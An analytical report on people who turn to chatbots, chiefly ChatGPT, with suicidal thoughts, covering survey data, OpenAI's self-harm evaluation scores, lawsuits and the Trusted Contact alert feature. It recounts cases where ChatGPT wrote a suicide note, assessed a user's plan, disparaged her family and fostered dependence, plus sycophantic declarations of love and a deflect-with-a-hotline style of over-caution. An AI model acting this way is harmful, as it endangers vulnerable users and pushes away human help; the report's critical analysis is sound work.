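Most people who use chatbots this way say it helps. Of the young people who had asked for mental health advice, 91.7% found it helpful, though most of them said "somewhat" rather than "very". In KFF's survey, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about mental health. Freedenthal cites a study of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general chatbot. Two-thirds said it had improved their mental health or well-being, 2.9% said it hadn't, and the rest said "maybe" or that it was complicated.

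The public as a whole is more sceptical. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that more Americans think chatbots mostly harm people who turn to them over loneliness, depression or stress than think they mostly help, though many weren't sure.

Users know more about their own experience, but their ratings are biased in chatbots' favor. People who get nothing from a chatbot tend to stop using it and may not volunteer for a study of people who confide in one. Surveys also can't include users who have died. McBain and colleagues suggest that young people may rate the advice highly because chatbots flatter them.

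### Why surveys and usage data disagree

About 20% of chatbot users go to chatbots for emotional support, but only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection. Both numbers can be right, because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of messages.

Take 100 ChatGPT users who each send 25 messages a week, which was about the average at the time of the study. In four weeks they send 10,000 messages. If 20 of them have one emotional conversation in that time, and it takes ten messages, the total is 200 emotional messages:

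200 ÷ 10,000 = 2%

So 20% of the users account for 2% of the messages, without any lying or misclassification. The same 2% could come from four people who each send 50 emotional messages a month. The two situations look the same in the usage data, but the second is much closer to therapy.

Surveys can also count conversations from months ago, such as asking ChatGPT for advice after a break-up last spring, which a sample of this week's messages would miss. They cover every chatbot, while OpenAI's data cover only ChatGPT. Survey respondents also decide for themselves what counts as emotional support. A student who asks how to tell his parents he has failed a course might report this to Pew as emotional support, while GPT-5 might classify the message as how-to advice.

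### Why people turn to a chatbot

Speed was the most common reason for using AI for health in KFF's survey. Of the people who had used AI for their physical or mental health in the past year, 65% said wanting quick advice or support was a major reason. Some 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately, 19% couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, the last two figures were 29% and 38%. All these percentages include people who asked only about their physical health, roughly half of the group.

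There is better evidence that cost and access matter for mental health. KFF found that uninsured adults were twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health advice (30% against 14%), but found no such difference for physical health. Uninsured people are younger on average, which explains some of the gap. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) describes a larger survey on health questions generally, in which 27% of recent users said they hadn't wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't.

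Many people who use chatbots for mental health advice already have access to care. Among the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed, 27.7% of those who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people currently seeing a therapist or other professional had about twice the odds of using AI for mental health as those who had never seen one. The most likely explanation is that people in treatment have more to talk about and can't reach their therapist at all hours.

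Availability at any hour matters most in a crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 people who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis, and 47 of them said it was always or often available then. Two-thirds had turned to ChatGPT. Only people who had used AI could take part, so the survey can't show how many people in crisis use it.

Privacy is a more complicated reason, because it can mean privacy from other people or from a company. KFF found that 77% of adults worry about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools, and the share is about the same among those who use AI for health. Many of these users evidently mind a company having their information less than they would mind a person knowing it. One of Freedenthal's readers liked that ChatGPT "leaves no trace and generates no paperwork", but chats normally stay in the user's account unless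 the user deletes them.

Some people with suicidal thoughts also turn to a chatbot because they fear what a human listener might do. One man who commented on Freedenthal's article had stopped confiding in his family after they called the police. Another reader wrote that people who talk to AI don't have to fear being hospitalized against their will. The reasons KFF reports don't include this fear, so there is no good estimate of how common it is. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people also feel they would burden others, and that a free, nonjudgmental chatbot that is always available has an obvious appeal.

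### Replacing, supplementing or bypassing care

A chatbot replaces care if someone stops seeing a therapist, or never starts, because of it. It supplements care if they do both. Ueda and colleagues asked 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they had gone more or less often since they started using AI:

| Group | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
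| All 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Currently seeing a professional | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users | 51% | 37% | 12% |

Most people used the chatbot in addition to whatever care they had. Heavy users are the exception, and suicidal thoughts are also more common among them. The survey can't show whether heavy use drives people out of therapy. Someone whose treatment ended for another reason, such as losing insurance, would also see a therapist less often and might talk to a chatbot more.

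KFF found that 42% of people who used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional. The others did not all use AI in place of a professional, since someone who wanted tips for exam nerves may never have needed a therapist.

Neither survey would identify people who bypass care as Sophie Rottenberg did, by continuing to see a therapist but telling only the chatbot the most important things.

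#### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington. In the autumn of 2024, anxious and sleeping badly, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a local therapist, and her parents took her to doctors about her physical symptoms. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg's therapist, parents and best friend had not known how bad things were.

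Months later, the friend asked to look at Sophie's laptop and found her conversations with ChatGPT, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Most were about everyday things, such as finding recipes, editing her CV and thinking of names for a puppy. But she had also given ChatGPT a popular set of instructions from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry, and she had told Harry about her suicidal thoughts.

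ChatGPT's early advice about her anxiety was reasonable, according to the radio version of NPR's story on Connecticut Public (2026). When she disclosed her suicidal thoughts, it suggested a therapist, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she contacted 988. ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note for her but later wrote one.

Sophie confided in ChatGPT even though she had a therapist and a family who were trying to help, so cost and waiting lists can't explain why she did. Reiley thinks the reason was shame, because her daughter had always been successful and falling apart felt to her like failure. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR and saw the same shame in it. She thinks ChatGPT should have explored why Sophie didn't want to tell her therapist.

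Her case also shows the limits of every measure above. If Ueda and colleagues had surveyed her, she could truthfully have said that she was seeing a professional at least as often as before, and they would have found no sign that ChatGPT was replacing professional care. OpenAI's usage study would probably have classed her requests for a morning routine and her questions about sleep as health and self-care, and her recipes as cooking. Very little of what she typed might have counted towards the 1.9%, even though she confided only in ChatGPT. OpenAI's 0.15% would have included her only in weeks when she wrote about a plan or intent, and she died eight months before OpenAI published that figure.

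Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, more of her daughter Sophie's pain would have shown in her relationships with real people, and that Sophie might still be alive. That is possible, but nobody knows what Sophie would have told people if ChatGPT hadn't existed. People hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots. Freedenthal cites a study in which half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week before they died.

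The case also can't show how often this happens. Sophie's conversations became public because a friend happened to look at her laptop and her mother is a journalist. Someone who uses ChatGPT to practice telling a therapist about suicidal thoughts, and then tells one, will rarely be in the news. Freedenthal also describes an essay by an anonymous software engineer who, like Sophie, had told only ChatGPT that she was suicidal. She showed it her suicide note and credits its reply with keeping her alive.

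## What answers people get, and whether the conversations help or harm

OpenAI's October 2025 post also covered how well ChatGPT answers people who write about suicide or self-harm. Most of the results for the updated model, GPT-5 Instant, came from tests on prepared conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. OpenAI also estimated how much the answers changed in real conversations with users.

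| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software's grades on more than 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 version | 91% met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% |
| Clinicians' ratings on hard conversations (n = 630) | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Reliability in hard, long conversations | No earlier figure | Over 95% |
| Answers in production traffic | GPT-5, August 2025 version | About 65% fewer that fell short |

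OpenAI set the standards itself, in the unpublished guide it calls a taxonomy. The figure of 630 is probably a count of answers, because OpenAI's sample sizes for its three categories add up to 1,814 and it says psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers.

Those clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Kappa, the measure used earlier for raters of suicide risk, removes it:

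kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the clinicians approved of half the answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28. Both ranges are far below the 0.94 or more that three psychiatrists reached when they graded how suicidal the writers of 20 forum posts were. The tasks differ, but clinicians seem to agree more easily on who is at risk than on what a chatbot should say to them. A score of 91% therefore means the answers mostly followed OpenAI's guide, but a good clinician could still object to some that passed.

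### Why the 9% can't be applied to 1.2 million people

ChatGPT failed 9% of the test, but OpenAI chose test conversations that were highly likely to produce bad answers and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying that rate by 1.2 million users therefore would not show how many suicidal people get a bad answer each week.

OpenAI described its offline tests in the system card addendum for GPT-5.1, published in November 2025. The tests are close to a worst case, and few real conversations start the way they do. The model being tested typically has to continue a very long conversation in which older models have already given bad answers, without following their example.

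If one real conversation in 100 were as hard as those in the test, and ChatGPT handled all the others well, the failure rate would be 9% of 1%, or 0.09%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one conversation, about 1,100 of them would get a bad answer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether one in 100 is right. People who talk to ChatGPT for hours also have many more chances to get a bad answer than people who send one message.

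A study of the mental health chatbot Ash, by researchers who included employees of its maker, found much higher failure rates on test sets about suicide and self-injury than in 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians reviewed the real conversations that software had flagged. They found no case of suicide risk in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-injury that got no crisis response. They may have missed other failures in the conversations that weren't flagged, and an answer that offers a crisis line can still be bad in other ways. Ash's low failure rate also can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT, which wasn't built for such conversations.

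The 65% fall measured in production traffic describes real use, but it is reported without a starting rate. The table below applies the fall to three invented starting rates, using the earlier rough estimate of 8.75 million messages a week with signs of suicidal thinking.

| Answers falling short before | After a 65% fall | Answers falling short each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | about 306,000 |
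| 1% | 0.35% | about 31,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.035% | about 3,100 |

OpenAI must have an estimate of the starting rate, because it couldn't have calculated the fall without one. The estimate may be poor. In the November addendum, the company said its live measurements during trials of new models have wide error bars because bad answers are very rare and the trials are small. Even so, if OpenAI had published a range, readers could have seen which row of the table is closest.

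Even that number would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI counts answers that "do not fully comply" with its guide, which could include anything from a clumsy referral to active encouragement. The 65% figure for suicide also reflects other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the time, so it can't be attributed entirely to the new model.

### Risk that builds up over time

A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after an earlier message about wanting to die. On 14 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when answering a later request. It had also introduced safety summaries, which carry such signs from one conversation to another.

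A safety summary is a short factual note about something a user said earlier that is relevant to a serious risk. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they relate to a serious concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should influence answers. OpenAI says the summaries are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies.

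In tests with long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe answers improved by 50%. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

OpenAI published no scores from before or after the change, but its percentages limit how high the earlier scores could have been. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe answers became one and a half times as large, the old share was at most two-thirds, because the new one can't exceed 100%. ChatGPT would then have failed to answer safely in at least a third of these hard long conversations in the spring of 2026, half a year after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a different set. By the same reasoning, the old share in the tests across conversations was at most 72%. OpenAI may instead have meant that it halved the failures,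 in which case these limits don't apply.

OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy is especially important here because a summary that mistakes a novelist's plot for the novelist's own plan could make ChatGPT more cautious in later conversations, and the user might never know why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, but such a test would be unlikely to detect a problem that seriously affects a few people.

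### Test scores in 2026

OpenAI publishes self-harm scores in the system cards that come with new models. The scores give the share of answers that do not break its policies. One test uses difficult examples drawn from production traffic and grades the last answer. The other has software play a distressed user who reacts to what ChatGPT writes, and grades every answer along the way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, has the fullest set:

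| Model | Hard examples | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 93.2% | 91.1% |

The June update was a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol reversed part of it. In simulated conversations, 9.9% of its answers were bad, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a difference OpenAI called statistically significant. OpenAI still released the model. It had seen no increase in bad answers about self-harm in trials with real users, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of measurement gave different results.

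Scores per answer also understate how often a conversation includes a bad answer. If 3.3% of answers break the rules and the errors are independent, a conversation with ten answers has a 29% chance of including at least one. At 9.9%, the chance is 65%. Real errors cluster, which lowers both figures. OpenAI also runs these tests without the additional safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, and its simulated users are deliberately adversarial.

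Scores from different system cards can't be combined into a trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from early May, gives GPT-5.3 Instant 92.4% in simulated conversations, and the August card gives it 81.6%. OpenAI attributes such differences to changes in its graders, policies and test sets, and to later versions of the models. One of the October 2025 results also changed. In the addendum published with the post, OpenAI reported that the update had raised the score for conversations expressing intent to self-harm from 87.4% to 93.3%. In the next addendum, two weeks later, the versions from before and after the update both scored 89.3%.

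Scores within the May card can be compared with each other, and the oldest of these three models scored highest in simulated conversations. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 97.6%, GPT-5.3 Instant 92.4% and GPT-5.5 Instant 91.3%. OpenAI described the last two as largely comparable. GPT-5.5 Instant was the default model when Trusted Contact launched that week.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further gains. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on conversations in which no single message reveals a risk of self-harm but the whole exchange does. OpenAI tested these conversations with and without safety signals from the user's other conversations. Two cheaper models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no significant change from their GPT-5.6 versions in simulated conversations. There is therefore no sign that Sol has recovered from August's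 drop.

Another limitation of all these scores is that the tests only measure whether the model broke a policy. The blogger thezvi made this point in *GPT 5.5*, while reviewing the card for a sister model, and saw no improvement in its self-harm results. A chatbot that gave everyone a crisis line number and then changed the subject might pass nearly every time. The man whose family had called the police got roughly that from Google's Gemini, according to his comment on Speaking of Suicide. He felt that the hotline existed to absolve other people of guilt. OpenAI does test for needless refusals, and says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, but that test covers sensitive topics in general and doesn't measure whether a suicidal person feels any better afterwards.

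### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for therapy. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, which they had trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. They gave four weeks' access to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put another 104 on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average in the Therabot group, and by much less in the waiting-list group.

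Little of this applies to ChatGPT, because the Dartmouth team controlled Therabot's training, and staff checked its messages and could step in. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it shows that Therabot was better than no treatment, but not that it was as good as a therapist. It also measured symptoms over several weeks. A trial would need far more than 210 people to detect an effect on suicide attempts, which are much rarer. The results make it plausible that typed conversation with software can relieve depression, but the trial didn't test whether an unsupervised general chatbot does so.

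There is much less evidence on suicidal people who use general chatbots. Freedenthal cites a study in which 3% of participants said a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. They volunteered this in answer to questions that weren't about suicide. The figure matches a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, in which 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, said the same.

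Those 30 reports deserve some weight because nobody prompted them, which also means the true share could be higher. But the students had all used Replika for more than a month, so the sample mostly excluded people who had quit because it upset or bored them, and there was no comparison group. Replika is also designed as a companion, which is closer to how Viktoria used ChatGPT than to how most people use it.

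According to Freedenthal, a woman told the Boston Globe that ChatGPT had stopped her from killing herself several times. The anonymous software engineer mentioned earlier had set an alarm to go off every three minutes and was trying to survive until the next one. In reply to her note, ChatGPT disputed each of her reasons for dying, using things she had told it in earlier conversations that a crisis counsellor who had never spoken to her would not have known.

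Freedenthal believes such accounts, and has spoken to more than one person whom ChatGPT helped. She also mentions a viral story about ChatGPT saving someone who was having a heart attack, which turned out to be a hoax that ChatGPT had written. Even if every account is true, counting them can't show whether the help outweighs the harm, because people who died can't post theirs.

OpenAI could produce better evidence than anyone else because it already compares model versions on live users before a release. The same comparison could measure which version leads more people to contact a crisis line, or to write a few days later that they have told someone about their suicidal thoughts. This would not measure suicide attempts but, unlike any of the published scores, it would measure what users do.

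### Viktoria

Viktoria, whose case the BBC investigated, moved from Ukraine to Poland at 17, after Russia invaded in 2022. In the summer of 2025, aged 20, she was lonely and homesick. Her mental health got worse, she spent time in hospital and lost her job, and after she was discharged she had no psychiatrist. In July she began discussing suicide with ChatGPT, in Russian.

The BBC obtained transcripts of a woman's conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. ChatGPT assessed a plan she described when it should have steered her away from it, and drafted a suicide note after she had said she didn't want to write one. It told her that her thoughts were the result of a brain malfunction. It sometimes said that it must not discuss methods. But in the transcripts the BBC saw, it never gave her a crisis number, recommended professional help or suggested that she speak to her mother, and it disparaged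 how her mother would react to her death. Dennis Ougrin, a professor of child psychiatry at Queen Mary University of London, thought the messages encouraged an exclusive relationship with ChatGPT that pushed her family aside. He considered the advice especially toxic because it came from what seemed to be almost a friend.

Viktoria did not act on the plan. She told the BBC that she felt worse as soon as she read the messages, and that they raised the risk of her killing herself. She then showed the messages to her mother and agreed to see a psychiatrist. Her health has improved.

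OpenAI's support staff told Viktoria's mother that the messages were "absolutely unacceptable" and violated its safety standards, and promised an urgent review. Four months later, OpenAI had not given the family any findings, and it didn't answer the BBC's questions about them. It told the BBC that Viktoria had been using an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the answers.

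That defence is partly fair, because the conversations took place before the October update. But they were also very long and emotionally close, and OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in such conversations. The engineer had also talked intimately with ChatGPT for months, which gave it the material to argue her out of dying. In Viktoria's case, months of similar intimacy gave its messages the authority of a friend.

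### The lawsuits

Many more lawsuits have followed the Raines' suit of August 2025. By December 2025, by Freedenthal's count, eight families had sued OpenAI over a relative's suicide or mental health crisis. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that a court had coordinated several mental health cases into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. On 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the Lebanese family's case, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to take his own life.

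The 33 suits don't represent 33 deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, filed three in October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, probably the same boy, and the press release describes the others as cases of mental health harm. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes one of the suits over deaths, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide.

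On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits share the same counsel and long identical passages, and many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media. The suits accuse OpenAI of a range of illegal conduct, so they are a poor guide to how many suicides ChatGPT may have contributed to.

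OpenAI denies responsibility. In response to a wrongful death suit over an American teenager, presumably the Raines' suit, it argued that ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. In its February post, the company asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. Even if both points are true, they don't settle the case, because ChatGPT can refer someone to a crisis line repeatedly and still give harmful answers in between, as it did with Sophie Rottenberg.

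KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports on families who have taken the company to court in San Francisco. It is still undecided whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Allegation, correlation and cause

A legal complaint sets out what one side intends to prove. Chat logs can confirm what the person and ChatGPT wrote to each other, but not what would have happened without the conversation.

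404 Media's *Tell Everyone* reports that Austin Gordon died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. When he told it in early 2024 that he loved it, it replied that it appreciated him. In 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which both users and the company found too sycophantic, ChatGPT told him that it loved him too and invited him to keep coming back whenever he needed to. The logs support the claim that ChatGPT deepened his attachment. They are weaker evidence that the attachment caused his death, because he had also just ended a relationship with a woman he still loved, which alone can put someone at risk.

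Counting deaths doesn't help much either. If ChatGPT's users are a tenth of adults and otherwise like everyone else, they would account for about 72,000 of the world's 720,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. Many of them would have mentioned their distress to it. Freedenthal counted 11 suicides publicly linked to any chatbot between March 2023 and December 2025, without claiming that chatbots caused them. Such a count can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, and because most families have no reason to search a relative's chats, it can't show that the harm is small either.

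Freedenthal makes a similar comparison with therapists. Roughly 10% of Americans who die by suicide, about 5,000 people a year, saw a mental health professional in the week before their death. They saw therapists because they were already at risk, so the figure isn't evidence that therapy caused their deaths. Many people confide in ChatGPT for the same reason. She adds that this does not excuse a company whose product is reckless.

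The evidence that a chatbot caused harm is strongest when its answer adds something specific, such as encouragement or practical help, and the person's state changes soon afterwards. Viktoria's conversations fit that description, and she survived and described their effect on her. They are good evidence that ChatGPT could make a suicidal person worse in mid-2025, but how often it did so is unknown. Courts have a narrower task. Plaintiffs in California generally have to show that a product was a substantial factor in the harm, which it can be even when other causes contributed.

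### Should suicidal people talk to chatbots at all?

Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, thinks suicidal people shouldn't use chatbots. "Chatbots should be contraindicated for suicidal patients," he has written, in a passage Freedenthal quotes. A treatment is contraindicated when a patient's condition makes it too dangerous to use. He objects because chatbots tend to validate what people tell them, and a suicidal person's beliefs are often the ones that most need challenging. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) blames OpenAI's business for this, because a safer chatbot would flatter people less and hold their attention less, and so would be less profitable.

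Freedenthal asked ChatGPT how it might reply to someone who felt worthless, unlovable and a burden, and its sample reply agreed that the person must feel like a burden. She would still rather people with suicidal thoughts talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided OpenAI can train it never to encourage or assist suicide. Many of them avoid professional help, and a chatbot might reach them. She also wants AI companies to employ permanent teams of mental health professionals who could take over a conversation when someone intends to act soon.

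The best reply to Frances is that nobody can enforce his rule. A doctor can withhold a drug, but nobody can stop people from mentioning suicide to a chatbot they already use for things like recipes. If the chatbot refuses to discuss it, they still have the thoughts and have also been turned away. Freedenthal argues that treating the subject as forbidden encourages secrecy and can feel like rejection. Frances seems to accept part of this, since most of his article is an interview about how to make chatbots respond better.

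His interviewee Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Rottenberg's log, gives the best reply to Freedenthal. Whiteside warns that suicidal thinking can become a habit because it brings relief, and she believes the same loop can occur with chatbots. If so, feeling better after a conversation with ChatGPT doesn't prove that it helped, because the relief might make someone more likely to have another such conversation and less likely to tell a person. Whiteside wants chatbots to act as "bridges" that help someone through the next ten minutes, say plainly that they are machines, and urge human contact more strongly as distress rises.

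So the two sides disagree more about what people would do without a chatbot than about what a good answer looks like. Even a mediocre conversation that ends with a crisis number may help someone who would otherwise tell nobody, but a warm, patient chatbot that scores well on OpenAI's tests could leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have told a friend. The disclosure studies described earlier suggest that both groups are large. Researchers could estimate their sizes by asking people who confided in ChatGPT whom else they had considered telling, and whether they later did.

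OpenAI has so far taken different approaches for teenagers and adults. Sam Altman has said that the company is training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with users under 18, even in fiction, while treating "adult users like adults". The approach for teenagers is close to Frances's rule, though ChatGPT is also supposed to point them towards parents, teachers or counsellors. A 15-year-old who can't face telling any of them may get little help from ChatGPT beyond that suggestion.

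## How many of these people Trusted Contact can reach

Trusted Contact, the alert OpenAI launched in May 2026, is the company's most direct attempt to involve another person when an adult is at risk. It works only for users who have opted in and whose chosen contact has agreed. OpenAI hasn't published how many users meet both conditions.

### From sign-up to alert

An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings and enters that person's email address and, ideally, phone number. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account but has to accept the invitation within a week. If they decline or don't respond, the user can choose someone else. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature is available for personal accounts in most countries but not for ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu.

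Once the contact has accepted, an alert takes four steps:

1. OpenAI's automated monitoring picks out a conversation that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
3. Someone from what OpenAI calls "a small team of specially trained people" reviews the case. The company tries to do this in under an hour.
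4. If the reviewer agrees that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes nothing the user wrote.

ChatGPT always warns the user before OpenAI's staff review a conversation under this feature or the contact hears about it. A user who regrets signing up might be able to remove the contact after seeing the warning, since OpenAI allows this at any time, but it is unclear whether that would stop an alert already under review.

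OpenAI's launch post describes the trigger in terms of self-harm, while its help page refers to suicide. Someone who injures themselves without wanting to die fits the first description but may not fit the second. OpenAI may have narrowed the feature or only changed the wording.

### Why there won't be 1.2 million alerts a week

Coverage of the launch, such as Engadget's, put the million figure next to the news of the feature, so a reader could easily assume that Trusted Contact would send about a million alerts a week. The number will be far smaller. For people in OpenAI's estimate, it depends on three unknown shares:

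alerts = 1.2 million × share enrolled × share flagged × share confirmed by reviewers

Suppose 1% of the 1.2 million people have a contact who accepted, the monitoring flags half of them, and reviewers confirm half of the flags. Then 3,000 contacts would get an alert each week, one for every 400 people in the estimate.

Enrolment limits how many people Trusted Contact can reach. If 1% are enrolled, no alert can be sent about at least 99% of the people in the estimate, however accurate the software and reviewers are. In this example, perfect detection would only double the number of alerts, as would raising enrolment to 2%.

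The calculation leaves out alerts about people who aren't in the estimate, and there could be many. OpenAI hasn't explained how a "serious safety concern" relates to the explicit signs it counted in 2025. The alert threshold may be stricter in some ways. For example, a man who describes a plan he abandoned years ago might count towards the 0.15% but give a reviewer no reason to alert his trusted contact. The threshold may also be looser in other ways. ChatGPT now considers warning signs from earlier conversations when it answers, and if the monitoring does the same, it could flag someone who has never mentioned a plan. Reviewers also only need to decide that a conversation "may indicate" a serious concern.

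Some people in the estimate can't use the feature at all, because it is for adults and the 0.15% presumably includes teenagers.

An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. A contact may be asleep when the message arrives, or may go days without checking the email address it was sent to. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone and says it is not an emergency service.

### How many cases reviewers would face

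If 1% of the 1.2 million people were enrolled and the monitoring flagged every one of them once a week, reviewers would have 12,000 cases a week:

12,000 ÷ 168 hours ≈ 71 an hour

The table shows how the load grows with enrolment. The last column assumes that each case takes ten minutes and that reviewers spend all of a 40-hour week on cases. OpenAI has published neither figure.

| Share of the 1.2 million enrolled | Cases a week | Cases an hour | Full-time reviewers |
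|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 7 | 5 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 71 | 50 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 357 | 250 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 714 | 500 |

A "small team" could manage the workload in the first row of the table and perhaps the second. If OpenAI's description was accurate at launch, either it expected few people at risk to enrol, or it set a much higher threshold than the one used for the 0.15% estimate, or its reviews take much less than ten minutes. The table uses the user total from October 2025. With today's 1.2 billion weekly users and the same rate, every number in the last three columns would be 50% higher.

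Meeting the one-hour target takes more staff than the average load would require, because cases won't arrive evenly. Twelve reviewers on duty could handle 72 cases an hour, just above the average load at 1% enrolment. If the load rose by half for six hours one evening, to 107 cases an hour, they would fall behind by about 35 cases an hour and end with a backlog of about 210. The next person flagged would wait almost three hours. Language differences make this harder, because a reviewer who reads only English can't help with a queue of conversations in Russian, the language Viktoria used.

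### What a false alarm costs

Most enrolled users will never be suicidal, but the software monitors their conversations too. Suppose 1% of all 800 million users enrolled, which is 8 million people, and the monitoring wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them each week. That would add 8,000 cases to the 12,000, and reviewers would face 119 an hour instead of 71.

Human review would stop most of these mistakes from reaching the contact. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false flags, 400 contacts a week would get an alert about someone who was not at risk. But ChatGPT warns the user before the review, so all 8,000 users would still be told that it might alert their contact. For example, a novelist working on a chapter about suicide could be told that ChatGPT might message her brother. She may ignore the warning, or she may turn off the feature and not have it if she needs it later.

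Even a mistaken alert is serious news for the contact. OpenAI's sample message names the user and says they recently "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It warns that the system may have misread the conversation but gives no time or details, so the contact can't tell an urgent case from a mistake without asking the user.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to find a private moment, listen and ask plainly about suicide. According to the research OpenAI refers to, asking does not increase suicidal thoughts, so an unnecessary check-in should do little harm beyond embarrassment. The risk is greater when the contact can't reach the user. OpenAI suggests trying another way and perhaps asking another trusted person to check on the user, and tells contacts to call emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate. A false alarm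 about someone whose phone is off could therefore bring the police to their door, which some people who confide in ChatGPT are trying to avoid.

OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. Many will feel responsible anyway, especially if they miss a message and the person turns out to have been in danger.

### Few users seem to know about it

In September 2026, four months after the launch, NPR looked into how ChatGPT tells people about Trusted Contact. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT and had never seen a mention of it. Neither had her editor or several other users they asked. Her colleague Megan Lim then signed up as a new user on her phone. She created an account and picked a voice, but saw no mention of the feature.

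Lim asked ChatGPT about Trusted Contact out loud. It replied that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee corrected it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't available in voice conversations and that the company was working on it. So in September, the feature didn't cover someone who had signed up but spoke about a suicidal plan instead of typing it.

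NPR's small, informal test showed that OpenAI wasn't telling every new user about the feature at sign-up, when doing so would have been easiest. The test can't show what share of users know about the feature.

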